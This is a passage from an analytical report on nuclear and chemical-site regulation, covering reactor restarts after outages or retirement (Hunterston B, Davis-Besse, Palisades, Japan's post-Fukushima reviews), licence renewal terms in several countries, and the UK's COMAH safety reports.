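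EDF then fell so far behind that the reactor connected to the grid only ten days before that deadline. In 2023 ASN had already agreed that EDF could wait to replace the head until the reactor's first major outage, which EDF later scheduled to begin in September 2026. Even with the extension, the head was due to be in service for less time than ASN had first been prepared to accept, because the original date would have allowed several years of operation if the reactor had started on time. A limit based on operating time would have made the extension unnecessary, though a fixed date gave EDF more reason to order the replacement while the reactor was still unfinished.

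## Restarting a reactor after an outage or a long shutdown

After first reaching full power, a reactor will stop and restart many times. Most stops are routine, and the operator refuels and inspects the reactor, expecting to find it in much the same condition as before. Other shutdowns follow a safety failure, and the operator must explain what went wrong before anyone can judge whether the plant is fit to run. A few American companies are also trying to restart retired reactors, which requires them to rebuild a workforce and regain the legal authority to operate, as well as check the machinery.

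### Britain's periodic shutdowns

Condition 28 of a British nuclear site licence requires the operator to keep a maintenance schedule for equipment that affects safety. Some of that work is possible only when the reactor is off, so condition 30 requires the operator to shut it down at the intervals in the schedule. ONR can agree to a longer interval, and can also require its consent before the reactor restarts. Under ONR's *LC30*, a guide for inspectors, ONR gives this consent only when the licensee has satisfied both itself and ONR that the plant can start up and run safely until the next periodic shutdown, years later.

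At Hinkley Point B, an older station next to Hinkley Point C, the interval was three years. ONR consented to Reactor 4's start-up on 25 May 2018, so EDF had to shut it down by 24 May 2021. EDF asked for another year, which would let the reactor complete two more runs, of about seven and five months, before it closed for good.

ONR's *Extension to Hinkley Point B Reactor 4 Operating Period* (2021) sets out four claims by EDF: the reactor had run satisfactorily, the 2018 inspection reports were satisfactory, nothing in the safety case ruled out the extension, and the risk would stay as low as reasonably practicable. To support these claims, EDF reviewed the plant area by area, identifying the work it would postpone and any past problems with the equipment. ONR's specialists examined samples of this evidence. The mechanical inspector queried how a company panel had reached one of its decisions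 that March, and wanted EDF to confirm that it would keep checking certain bolts on the gas circulators, which drive coolant through the core, whenever it removed the cover.

ONR also estimated how much the delay would add to the risk. If a standby component fails rarely, at a rate of λ per year, and engineers test it every T years, it spends an average of about λT/2 of the time out of action without anyone knowing. Extending the interval from three years to four therefore makes an undetected failure a third more likely. But when an ONR specialist put the longer interval into a model of the whole reactor, the estimated frequency of the most serious class of accident rose only from 7.38 to 7.49 per million years, or 1.5 percent. None of the components tested only during these shutdowns contributed much to the risk.

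Reactor 4 had also been idle for long periods since 2018. By May 2022 it would have spent at most 1,011 days at power, compared with 1,095 in a full three-year run. The shorter running time is a good argument about wear but a weaker one about corrosion, which can continue while a reactor is off. On 13 May 2021, 11 days before the deadline, ONR accepted the inspector's recommendation to agree.

### Cracked graphite at Hunterston B

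Three years was far too long an interval for cracking in the graphite cores of Hinkley Point B and its sister station in Scotland, Hunterston B. The cores were made of bricks, with channels for the fuel and control rods. The bricks crack after decades of radiation, and EDF could not replace them. At Hunterston B, inspections found cracks in the main population of fuel bricks in Reactor 3 in October 2015 and in Reactor 4 in September 2017, according to ONR. EDF took both reactors offline for inspections in 2018.

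To restart the reactors, EDF had to show that the control rods could still enter the core, that the fuel could still move, and that gas could still flow through to cool it. This had to hold in normal running, during faults and after a severe earthquake. EDF and ONR used inspections of the core and models of how the cracks would spread to decide how long each reactor could run before the next inspection.

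World Nuclear News' *EDF Energy gets go-ahead to restart Hunterston B Reactor 4* reported the first permission to restart, in 2019. ONR announced permission for Reactor 3 in August 2020 (ONR, 2020) and for Reactor 4 that September (ONR, 2020). It announced the final two permissions in 2021 (ONR, 2021).

| Permission | Reactor | Limit, terawatt days | Approximate run |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | 4 | 16.025 | 4 months |
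| August 2020 | 3 | 16.425 | 6 months |
| September 2020 | 4 | 16.25 | 6 months |
| April 2021 | 3 | 16.7 | 6 months |
| April 2021 | 4 | 16.52 | 6 months |

The limits apply to the total heat the core has produced over its life. The last permission for Reactor 4 raised its limit by 0.27 terawatt days, equal to 1,500 megawatts of heat for 180 days. Radiation damage to graphite builds up with the heat produced, so a heat limit follows the damage more closely than a calendar date would. It also avoids the problem the fixed date caused at Flamanville.

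The earlier safety case for Reactor 3 set both an operating allowance for cracks and a limit on the damage the core could tolerate. According to ONR, the new case kept only the damage limit. An operator that removes a limit while its plant is getting worse deserves suspicion, but short runs with an inspection after each one can serve much of the same purpose, provided the cracks spread no faster than the model predicts. EDF closed the station in January 2022, although NucNet reported that it had approval to operate until March 2023.

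### Refuelling without permission in the United States

An American operator doesn't need the NRC's permission to restart after an ordinary refuelling outage. Its licence already authorises operation, and the technical specifications list what must be working before the reactor enters each stage of start-up. NRC inspectors at the site watch the work and can raise objections. More than 90 American reactors refuel every 18 to 24 months, so requiring consent would mean around 50 or 60 decisions a year, nearly all favourable.

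Without a routine hold point before restart, the NRC depends on operators to look for problems and report them, and on its own willingness to order a shutdown when it suspects a problem. Both were in doubt at Davis-Besse, a 935-megawatt reactor in Ohio.

### Davis-Besse

In 2001, operators of some American reactors found cracks in the tubes that carry the control rod drives through the head of the reactor vessel. Reactor coolant contains boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel if it leaks out. The NRC wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect these tubes by 31 December. FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, wanted to wait to inspect that reactor until its refuelling outage the following spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor down but settled for an inspection starting on 16 February 2002.

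That March, workers repairing one of the tubes found a cavity in the steel beside it. Nuclear Engineering International reported that boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the head, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the coolant. Ultrasonic testing showed a second, much smaller cavity nearby.

The NRC sent FirstEnergy a confirmatory action letter recording the company's commitments to find the root cause and get the NRC's approval before restarting. This requirement for approval resembles one of ONR's derived hold points, since the company agreed to it but the NRC could have issued an order instead. FirstEnergy expected the repairs to add 60 to 90 days to the outage.

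The Davis-Besse outage lasted about two years. The NRC set up an oversight panel on 29 April 2002, according to *EA-03-214*, the NRC letter that later closed the restart conditions. The panel followed a procedure for long shutdowns caused by significant performance problems. NRC's *Davis-Besse IMC 0350 Panel Process Plan* (2004) called for establishing root causes early so that the agency could judge whether the company's corrections were adequate. The panel also kept a restart checklist, with separate items for the readiness of the plant's systems and of its operators.

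Beyond the damaged steel, FirstEnergy also had to show that it had dealt with problems in its management and safety culture, according to NEI Magazine. It finished refuelling in February 2003 and hoped to restart that April. But a September test at normal operating pressure and temperature revealed problems with how staff operated the plant. After a readiness inspection in December, an NRC team had to return to check the company's corrections.

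FirstEnergy made its case for restarting the reactor at a public meeting on 12 February 2004. According to the NRC's *0350 Oversight Panel for 2004*, the agency had said beforehand that it would not answer the request there, which gave the panel time to deliberate in private. The NRC approved the restart on 8 March.

### Japan's reviews after Fukushima

Japan shut down all 54 of its reactors after the Fukushima Daiichi accident in March 2011. Parliament created a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), in 2012, and stricter requirements took effect in July 2013. The requirements also apply to existing reactors, so each operator has to show that its plant meets them.

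*The flow of review and inspection for checking conformity* (NRA, 2015) describes three reviews that the NRA conducts in parallel. The NRA decides whether to permit changes to the basic design, which includes questions about the site, and whether to approve the detailed design and the operator's safety rules. The operator then inspects the finished work, and the NRA checks how well it did so and issues a certificate if satisfied. Before April 2020, NRA inspectors carried out these inspections themselves. Until the certificate arrives, the operator may run the reactor only for tests. In practice, the operator also needs local consent, which the NRA doesn't consider.

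By March 2025 the NRA had received applications for 27 reactors and granted the first permission to 17, according to the NRA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety National Report of Japan* (2025). The NRA refused one, Tsuruga 2, on 13 November 2024.

#### Tsuruga 2

The NRA bars operators from placing important safety buildings on the surface trace of a fault that may move in future. At Tsuruga, geologists studied the K fault, near the reactor. The NRA concluded that nobody could rule out that the fault had moved in roughly the past 120,000 years, or that it continued into a fracture zone directly beneath the reactor building. The NRA's refusal was the first under the 2013 requirements, according to JAIF, a Japanese nuclear industry association. The review took nine years, including a two-year suspension over documentation problems, according to S&P Global's *Japan's NRA calls JAPC president to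 appear* (2024).

The NRA found that the operator, Japan Atomic Power, had failed to rule out that the fault was active and ran under the reactor, though it did not find that this was the case. Tomoyuki Sugiyama, the commissioner in charge of the review, said that an applicant must show that it meets every requirement and that a single failure forces a refusal. This standard is hard to meet when some of the evidence lies beneath an existing building, and it could keep a safe reactor shut. But engineers can strengthen a building against shaking much more easily than against the ground splitting beneath it, so the NRA had good reason to demand firm evidence. Japan Atomic Power said it would investigate further and apply again.

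#### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran Fukushima Daiichi, also had to satisfy the NRA that it could be trusted to run a plant. Someone at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa station had used an ID card without authorisation in September 2020, and a partial failure of security equipment there came to light in January 2021. The NRA carried out 4,268 hours of additional inspections before concluding in December 2023 that TEPCO could be expected to keep improving on its own.

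TEPCO started Unit 6 on 21 January 2026 but suspended operations within hours, after an alarm sounded. It resumed on 9 February and planned to begin commercial operation on 18 March, but a minor electrical leak from the generator delayed this. *Japan’s TEPCO resumes operations; Monday earthquake triggers response* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the NRA issued its certificates and commercial operation began on 16 April. The trial running, like the staged tests at a new reactor, exposed faults that a document review would not have found.

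Unit 6 was the fifteenth Japanese reactor to restart, and the count was still 15 in October 2026, according to *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026), an overview by the news site Nippon.com. Operators have permanently retired 21 of the original 54 reactors, and just under half of the remaining 33 have restarted. Hokkaido Electric expects to restart its Tomari station in 2027. TEPCO has postponed a second restart at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa because of a construction problem (Paraskova, 2026, *Japan's Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart*).

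The reviews rely heavily on what operators submit. In January 2026 it emerged that Chubu Electric had falsified earthquake data for its Hamaoka station. In July the NRA announced that the company had tried to conceal data after the investigation began. In September Chubu withdrew its application to restart two reactors there, and its president and chairman resigned.

### Bringing back Palisades and Crane

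No commercial reactor is known to have generated electricity again after its owner began decommissioning it, according to Newsday's *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026). Three American plants are now trying to restart with up to $4.4 billion in Department of Energy loans: Palisades in Michigan, the Crane Clean Energy Center on Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and Duane Arnold in Iowa. All three closed before their licences expired, largely because their electricity was too expensive.

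When an American reactor is retired, its owner certifies to the NRC that the reactor has permanently stopped operating and that the fuel has been removed from the vessel. The licence remains in force but no longer allows the owner to run the reactor or put fuel back in the vessel. NRC rules have no procedure for reversing this. In 2021 the agency rejected a petition to create one, reasoning that it could deal with any request under its existing rules.

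The restart of Palisades tested that approach. Its previous owner, Entergy, shut the plant down in May 2022, removed the fuel and transferred the licence to Holtec, which was to dismantle the plant. Unlike Darlington's owner, which had always meant to bring its reactors back, Holtec announced its restart plan only after taking over a retired plant. It asked the NRC for an exemption from the operating restriction that the shutdown certifications had triggered, amendments restoring the operating requirements to the licence, and a transfer of the licence to an operating company. The NRC approved the requests in July 2025, and Palisades regained operating status on 25 August. Holtec did not need a new licence because the original, which ran until 2031, had never ended.

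The NRC thus assembled a restart process from tools meant for other purposes. That was quicker than writing a rule, and most of the plant had already been through decades of NRC oversight. But nobody had first settled in public what standard a revived reactor should meet. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists argues that the owners should spend more on safety, because engineers designed these plants for the natural disasters of their era and climate change is making extreme weather worse. His objection applies to many reactors that never closed, so it isn't a reason to single out the revived ones, although upgrades are easier while a plant is shut.

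Holtec began loading fuel at the end of August 2026. Loading stopped in September because a fuel assembly had tilted after the loading machine released it. Engineers took two weeks to design and build a machine to retrieve it. By 30 November all 204 assemblies were in place and Holtec had closed the vessel, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). The reactor was not yet critical. Holtec still had to finish testing the safety systems and bring the coolant to working temperature and pressure.

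Crane is further behind. Its owner, Constellation, closed the reactor in 2019. The NRC finished its environmental review in September 2026 and found no significant impact (World Nuclear News, *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart*, 2026), but it had yet to reauthorise operation. In July, federal regulators had said the plant was on track to generate electricity by the middle of 2027 (The Express, *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses*, 2026). Constellation's own target was some time before the end of that year (Acharya, *Three Mile Island restart closes in on NRC approval*, 2026).

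### What the operator must show

After a safety failure, the operator has to find the cause, because otherwise a repaired part may fail again. The immediate cause usually has causes of its own. At Davis-Besse, acid corroded a cavity in the reactor vessel head, but the acid had been leaking for years, so the NRC also needed to know why nobody had stopped it. Replacing the vessel head alone would not have kept the same organisation from missing another leak.

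The operator also has to know how far the problem extends, both within the plant and at others like it. After Davis-Besse, the NRC ordered inspections of vessel heads at other reactors. False data can be harder to trace than corrosion, which ultrasonic testing can detect. Once an operator has falsified one set of earthquake figures, inspectors have to question everything else it submitted.

During a long shutdown, still water can corrode pipes, seals harden, and manufacturers stop making spare parts. Japanese rules require special maintenance during such shutdowns. At Palisades, inspections in 2024 found corrosion cracks in many of the steam generator tubes, which separate the reactor's radioactive coolant from the water that drives the turbine, and Holtec had to reinforce tubes with internal sleeves. A plant that nobody expected to run again poses a particular problem because its owner had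 little reason to pay to preserve it.

Staff lose skills as well. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 was shut down for almost 14 years, long enough for people to train and qualify as operators without ever running a reactor at power. Simulators help, but they reproduce only the faults that someone has thought to program. Todd Allen, a nuclear engineer at the University of Michigan, compares reviving a plant to restarting a car after a few idle years, when the driver still needs a valid licence and every part has to work. The comparison somewhat understates the difficulty, because a reactor needs several shifts of people who have practised working together.

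### The cost of staying shut

While a reactor is idle, its owner still has to pay staff and repay loans, and someone has to buy electricity from elsewhere. The US Energy Information Administration expects Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 to generate 9,500 gigawatt-hours a year (EIA, 2026). If each megawatt-hour from gas costs $80 more than one from the reactor, a shutdown costs an extra $760 million a year, or about $2 million a day.

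On those figures, another month of checks costs $62 million. If a severe accident would cost $200 billion, the month is worth it when it lowers the chance of one by at least 1 in 3,200. That is a high threshold, because a well-run reactor's chance of a severe accident over a whole year should be much smaller than that. A regulator therefore can't justify a month's delay on a general sense that more checking would help, but it can do so much more easily when there is a specific unexplained defect or a known type of damage that nobody has looked for.

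The pressure can come from governments as well as owners. In late October 2026, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, said during a visit that the Palisades reactor would start within a few weeks (Carmody and Smith, 2026, *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away*). His department is financing the restart. The NRC doesn't answer to the energy secretary, but a public forecast like that makes any later delay look like a failure.

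The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the agency had let Davis-Besse run past the end of 2001 largely to spare FirstEnergy the expense of an early shutdown. The two-year outage cost the company about $600 million in repairs and replacement power. The postponement didn't cause most of that bill, because an inspection in December 2001 would have found much the same cavity. It gave FirstEnergy about seven more weeks of generation, during which only the thin steel lining kept the coolant in.

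## Setting and renewing the length of a nuclear licence

Most regulatory checkpoints come before something the operator wants to start, but a reactor that is running well can also reach one because enough time has passed. In the United States, the licence expires and the operator must renew it to keep the reactor running. In Britain and France, the licence has no end date, but the operator must carry out a full safety review every ten years.

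An end date on a licence is less strict than it sounds. The plant must stop unless the regulator agrees to more time, but American renewal covers much less than a British or French review, and a reactor can run for years past the date on its licence.

### Why American licences last 40 years

Congress based the 40-year maximum in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 on economic and antitrust considerations, not on how long a reactor could safely run. According to NRC's *Additional Information on Orientation*, it modelled the Act on the law for radio stations, which held renewable licences lasting several years. It chose 40 years because customers typically took about that long to pay off a power plant through their bills. NRC's *Reactor License Renewal Overview* also mentions antitrust concerns about utilities gaining too much market power.

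Both reasons matter much less by the time a licence comes up for renewal. Customers have usually paid for the plant by then. A federal appeals court also ruled that the NRC doesn't have to conduct an antitrust review for renewal, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *American Pub. Power Ass'n v. NRC* (1993).

The 40-year figure later acquired some engineering meaning. Designers who expected a 40-year licence may have built some parts to last 40 years. For example, an engineer might have calculated that a pipe could survive the heating and cooling of 40 years of start-ups, without checking whether it could survive 60.

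### What renewal covers

The NRC can currently add up to 20 years to a licence at a time, with no limit on the number of renewals. Its renewal rule, first issued in 1991 and revised in 1995, is based on the assumption that ordinary oversight already keeps running plants safe and that ageing is the main new problem in later decades. The operator therefore doesn't have to show that an old plant meets the latest standards. The plant's existing requirements and commitments carry forward into the new term.

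NRC staff concentrate on long-lived parts that are passive, meaning they work without moving, such as the reactor vessel, the containment and the steam generators. Routine tests usually reveal a worn pump because it delivers less water or vibrates more, but steel that radiation has made brittle may look normal until it is under stress. The NRC leaves pumps and other active equipment to the plant's maintenance and monitoring programmes. It also excludes parts that workers replace regularly.

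For each part under review, the operator must show how it will manage ageing, perhaps by inspecting the part more often. It must also recheck any calculation that assumed a 40-year life. Inspectors visit the plant to check that the programmes for managing ageing exist and match the application, and other staff review the environmental effects. Members of the public can ask for a hearing, but the safety review does not cover some of the things that most worry a plant's neighbours, such as whether the evacuation plan still works after the local population has grown, or whether the original estimate of the worst flood is out of date.

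### Reactors with permission to run for 80 years

A first renewal extends a reactor's licence from 40 years to 60, and a second extends it to 80. NRC's *Status of Subsequent License Renewal Applications*, last updated in July 2025, lists 13 reactors with a second renewal and 12 more under review. The Department of Energy (2026) lists all 25 as approved as of June 2026. They are just over a quarter of the 94 US reactors.

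The reviews have become faster. In late 2023 the commissioners told staff to return to an 18-month schedule for them. NRC's *License Renewal Progress* describes the changes that followed, including less scrutiny of matters covered in earlier reviews and the use of artificial intelligence to streamline the safety evaluation. The 2026 reviews for the Hatch and Robinson plants took 12 months or less, according to Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026).

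None of the 25 reactors has reached 60 years yet, since the oldest entered commercial service in 1970. No large power reactor has yet reached 80, so the case for running these that long rests on research, inspections and experience with younger plants.

### The proposal for 40-year renewals

The NRC's July 2026 proposal would raise the maximum length of a licence renewal from 20 years to 40. A reactor now in its first renewal could then be licensed to run for 100 years in total, and one in its second for 120.

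When the NRC adopted the 20-year limit in 1991, it wanted "a useful opportunity to validate and reassess" what it knew about ageing. It now says experience has revealed no fundamental gap in that knowledge that operators couldn't deal with. This is decent evidence about the fifth and sixth decades of a reactor's life but much weaker evidence about the ninth and tenth. NRC guidance on second renewals covers only up to 80 years, so an applicant that wanted longer would have to consider what the guidance leaves out.

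The proposal would also remove the rule that an operator can't apply to renew its licence more than 20 years before it expires. The rule was partly meant to ensure that a plant had run long enough to reveal ageing problems. Without it, the operator of a fairly new reactor could apply for permission to run it until it is 80 years old, and the evidence could be more than 30 years old when the extra term began. The NRC responds that similar plants now provide plenty of experience, that the operator of an unusual design would have to explain how it would deal with the uncertainty, and that inspections would continue throughout.

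A 40-year renewal would also create a legal complication. A renewed licence currently replaces the old one as soon as the NRC issues it, and the NRC can use the renewed licence's conditions to make the operator set up new inspection programmes before the extra years begin. But the Act limits any single licence to 40 years, so a 40-year renewal could not take effect until the old licence ended. The NRC would then need another way to enforce the preparations, and it asked the public for suggestions.

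If a gap in knowledge about ageing appeared at a random point in a licence term and nobody noticed it until the next formal review, the average delay would be 5 years with ten-yearly reviews, 10 years with 20-year terms and 20 years with 40-year terms. Everyday inspections should catch many problems sooner, so the real difference would be smaller, but longer terms do rely more on those inspections.

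The final rule was expected in December 2026, according to Nuclear News. A separate proposal, also from July, would exclude licence renewals from detailed environmental review (Holland & Knight, a law firm, 2026). Environmental reviews already rely partly on a study covering all plants, and a federal appeals court upheld that approach that July (Patel, 2026, *Federal Court Upholds NRC’s Generic Severe-Accident Review for Nuclear Plant License Renewals*).

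### Renewal without the advisory committee

The NRC is also ending the requirement that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards review every renewal application. It published the change on 17 November 2026 as a direct final rule (91 FR 73647), which takes effect without a separate proposal unless it draws significant objections. Comments close on 17 December, and the rule is due to take effect on 1 February 2027. The commissioners could still ask the committee to review an unusual renewal.

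In *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), an announcement carried by Newsroom America, the NRC argued that its advisory committee should focus on novel and safety-significant issues. It also cited the licensing deadlines in a 2025 presidential order.

The saving from no longer requiring the committee to review renewals looks small. In an investment newsletter, *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, Gayed (2026) cites estimates of 87.5 hours of review, about two weeks of one person's work, and $23,000 in travel for each of 85 expected renewals. Gayed also blames the committee for months of delay, but the NRC finished the Hatch and Robinson reviews within a year while the committee's review was still mandatory.

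The loss may also be small when an application closely follows 25 earlier ones. But the committee's advice would be most useful on an application to run past 80 years, and under the new rule the commissioners would get that advice only if they asked for it.

### Ten-year reviews in Britain and France

Condition 15 of a British nuclear site licence requires a periodic safety review, in which the operator examines the plant's condition, how it will age before the next review, and how it compares with modern standards. An American operator seeking renewal does not have to make the comparison with modern standards.

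Old reactors rarely meet modern standards, so falling short doesn't automatically close them. The operator must make the improvements that are reasonably practicable, usually under a programme with agreed dates. If a shortfall is too serious to wait, ONR can order the plant to shut down, or withhold consent for it to restart after its next maintenance shutdown. Much of the review's effect therefore depends on these other powers. Ten years between reviews can also be far too long when a problem develops quickly, as the graphite cracking at Hunterston B did.

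French reactors follow a similar cycle. During a long outage every ten years, EDF tests the main cooling circuit above its normal pressure, inspects the reactor vessel and measures how much the containment leaks. It also compares the plant with newer safety objectives and reports to the nuclear safety authority, which can set conditions for continued operation.

In July 2011 ASN found that Fessenheim 1, then France's oldest operating reactor, could run for another ten years if EDF thickened its concrete base by mid-2013 and added a backup means of cooling. The existing base might not have held a molten core for long enough. EDF did the work, but the plant closed in 2020 because of a political decision.

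In February 2021 ASN set conditions for running France's 32 oldest remaining reactors beyond 40 years. It wanted EDF to bring their safety closer to that of the EPR, a design several decades newer. EDF could spread the work at each reactor over several years, so a reactor could keep running with some improvements unfinished. This arrangement has the same weakness as postponing items from one commissioning hold point to the next, but shutting all 32 reactors until EDF had finished the work would have removed a large part of France's electricity supply.

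### Canada's fixed terms

In Canada, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission sets the length of each licence, and the operator must also carry out a safety review every ten years. In 2022 the owner of the Point Lepreau station in New Brunswick asked for a 25-year licence. The Peskotomuhkati Nation, whose homeland includes the site, wanted a much shorter term, and the Commission granted ten years.

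A shorter licence term gives the public another hearing sooner. This has some value even if inspectors already know all they need to know about the plant, because a periodic safety review is mostly a discussion between engineers.

| | Length of licence | What the scheduled review covers | If the regulator hasn't decided in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Up to 40 years, then renewals of up to 20 | Ageing of passive, long-lived parts | The plant keeps running if the operator applied early enough |
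| Britain | No end date | The whole safety case, against modern standards | The plant keeps running |
| France | No end date | The whole plant, against newer safety objectives | The plant keeps running |
| Canada | Set by the Commission | The whole plant, against modern standards | The operator must stop when the licence ends |

### Whether expiry stops anything

If an American operator applies for renewal at least five years before its licence expires, the old licence stays in force until the NRC decides, so the plant can keep running past the expiry date. Without this rule, a slow regulator or a determined opponent could close a sound plant just by prolonging the review.

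Unit 2 at Indian Point, north of New York City, ran for almost five years past its licence's original expiry date while it waited for renewal. Its owner, Entergy, applied in 2007 to renew the licences of Units 2 and 3, and New York State and the environmental group Riverkeeper contested the application. Unit 2's licence was due to expire in September 2013, but the NRC didn't renew it until September 2018. By then Entergy had agreed in a settlement to close both units by 2021, citing low electricity prices and rising costs. They shut in 2020 and 2021. The dispute probably gave the state some bargaining power, but so did its control over water permits.

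The NRC can also relax the five-year requirement. In 2023 it let the owner of Diablo Canyon in California apply late and keep the same protection. Unit 1's licence passed its original expiry date in November 2024 while the NRC was still reviewing the application.

The NRC is not known to have refused a renewal after a full review. However, owners tend not to apply for plants that they expect to fail or can't afford to repair, so the lack of refusals doesn't prove that renewal is a formality. The Yankee Rowe reactor in Massachusetts was meant to be one of the first to seek renewal. While its owner was preparing to apply, questions arose about whether radiation had made the reactor vessel too brittle. The owner shut the reactor in 1991 and closed it for good the next year, although its licence ran until 2000. The prospect of renewal had helped to expose a serious doubt about the reactor, but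 the NRC's record doesn't show the case as a refusal.

In December 2019, the two reactors at Turkey Point in Florida became the first to receive second licence renewals from the NRC. In February 2022 the commissioners reversed their earlier ruling, decided that the general environmental study behind the renewals had covered only first renewals, and cut the licences back to 2032 and 2033. The Breakthrough Institute's *NRC revises previously issued subsequent license renewal for existing nuclear power plants* describes this as a legal decision, not a technical finding about running beyond 60 years. The NRC later completed a new environmental review and restored the original end dates, which NucNet gives as 2052 and 2053. Neither reactor had to stop, because each had about ten years left on its first renewal.

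On 7 February 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator approved ten more years of operation for Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1, which was about to turn 40. The tsunami struck 32 days later. Japanese reactor licences had no end date then, so the approval was not a licence renewal, although it is often described as one. It followed a review of ageing that operators had to repeat every ten years. The accident began when the tsunami knocked out the power supplies for the cooling systems, a failure that the ageing review was not designed to prevent.

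TEPCO already had the missing information. In 2008 it had calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, where the ground beside Unit 1 was about 10 metres above sea level. It gave the regulator that figure on 7 March 2011, a month after the approval. Japan also had periodic safety reviews, but they had not led anyone to raise the plant's defences. A broader review would therefore have helped only if someone had used it to reconsider the estimate of the worst tsunami.

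Japan later adopted a 40-year limit, with one extension of up to 20 years. Since June 2025, operators have been able to exclude some long shutdowns from the count.

The NRC's reply to such cases is that it relies mainly on continuous oversight. If it finds a danger, it can order changes or a shutdown the same day, regardless of when the licence expires. After Fukushima, it ordered all American plants, including those with recently renewed licences, to obtain extra backup equipment, rather than waiting decades for every licence to expire.

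That reply is strong for dangers that the regulator recognises, but weaker for gradual changes in what counts as safe enough. The NRC generally has to show that a new requirement would bring a substantial safety benefit worth the cost, unless the requirement is necessary for adequate protection or for compliance with existing rules. At a British or French ten-year review, by contrast, the operator has to compare its plant with modern standards and justify any gap it doesn't close.

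Continuous oversight can also miss the kind of damage that renewal is meant to address. The vessel head at Davis-Besse was a passive, long-lived part that corroded for years while the NRC had inspectors at the plant. The licence was not due to expire until 2017, so its expiry date would not have prompted an earlier inspection.

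## Opening or altering a major-hazard chemical site

A company that wants to open a large chemical site in Britain must send the regulator a safety report and wait for the regulator's conclusions, once before building and again before operating. *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (2015), known as COMAH, impose these duties. British chemical sites have no equivalent of the nuclear site licence, so their operators have nothing to renew. HSE's *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)* explains that the regulator is normally HSE acting jointly with the environment agency for England, Scotland or Wales. ONR takes HSE's place at nuclear sites.

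COMAH sorts sites into two tiers by the quantity of dangerous substances they hold. For hydrogen, the lower tier starts at 5 tonnes and the upper tier at 50, according to the Scottish Government's *Hydrogen*, a guide for developers. A lower-tier operator must notify the regulator and write an accident prevention policy, but only an upper-tier operator has to submit safety reports and wait for the regulator's response.

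### The report before construction

The first report describes a plant that has not yet been built. HSE's *Mechanical Engineering Aspects of Safety Report Assessment*, written for inspectors, lists what they look for at this stage: the conceptual design, the major accidents that could happen, the equipment that would contain dangerous substances, and the specifications and design codes for the main items. The company should also show that it considered inherent safety when it chose the design. Inherent safety means removing or reducing a hazard, for example by storing 20 tonnes of a gas instead of 60, before relying on alarms and valves to control it.

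Inspectors look closely at layout. A vessel that bursts can throw fragments into nearby equipment, so the report should explain how far apart the equipment stands and which way it faces. It should also cover access for maintenance and whether cranes would have to lift loads over running plant.

The report can't include weld inspections, test results or much of the detailed engineering, because none of that exists yet. *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1999* said that a company need not supply information it could not reasonably be expected to have. The section of the 2015 Regulations on preparing reports has no such sentence, but HSE's guidance accepts that the timing limits what inspectors can assess. A company building a site in phases over several years, as often happens with underground gas storage, may send its reports in instalments.

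The timing also creates a risk that the design will be fixed before the regulator reads about it. COMAH forbids the company to start construction, but not to finish the drawings or order equipment. The Scottish Government suggests sending the report three to six months before construction. By then, a company may have chosen its process, settled the layout and ordered vessels that take a year to make. If the inspectors then conclude that two tanks are too close together, the company can object to the cost of a redesign. Talking to the regulator early reduces this risk, as does sending the report in instalments with the layout first.

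### The report before operation

The second report updates the first. It describes significant design changes, adds what the company learned from the detailed engineering, and explains how staff will manage the hazards of commissioning. On a large project, it should also explain how the operator will deal with defects that the contractors have not fixed by handover. HSE's guidance warns that even a "low-risk" defect, such as unfinished painting on pipework, can weaken the plant later if nobody fixes it.

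The operator doesn't have to resend information that remains valid. Inspectors can likewise mark a criterion as "previously met" if an earlier assessor was satisfied. This avoids a lot of repeated work, but it relies on the operator to notice when something is out of date. For example, if the company moves the control room closer to the storage tanks during detailed design, the blast calculation on file is correct only for the old position, and someone has to notice that.

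### Conclusions without approval

Regulation 9(7) requires the operator to wait for the regulator's conclusions at both stages, but those conclusions don't have to be favourable. Under regulation 22 of *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015*, the regulator must either send its conclusions or, if necessary, prohibit operation. It must do so within a reasonable period, but the regulation doesn't specify a number of days.

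Regulation 23 requires the regulator to prohibit operation if the operator's measures for preventing and mitigating major accidents are "seriously deficient". The regulator may also prohibit operation if the operator has not sent a required report or notification on time. To prohibit operation, the regulator serves a notice that gives the reasons for the prohibition and the date it takes effect. The operator can appeal to an employment tribunal.

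The main test concerns the safety measures rather than the quality of the report. HSE's guidance gives having no system for maintaining and inspecting critical equipment as an example of a potential serious deficiency, but it classes failing to describe the design standards as a significant omission from the report. A safe plant with a badly written report would therefore not necessarily be found seriously deficient, although the regulator would want the report corrected.

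Regulation 23 also covers only operating a site or bringing it into operation, not building it. A company that received very critical conclusions on its first report could start construction without breaching regulation 9(7), though inspectors have other powers under general safety law. Few companies would spend hundreds of millions of pounds on a plant the regulator had already criticised. But if one did, the regulator would have to decide whether to stop a finished plant from opening, which an early gate is supposed to prevent.

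The Scottish Government's guide states that COMAH is not a permissioning or licensed regime, since its central duty is to take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents. It is true that nobody issues a permission, but having to wait for the conclusions has much the same practical effect on a new upper-tier site.

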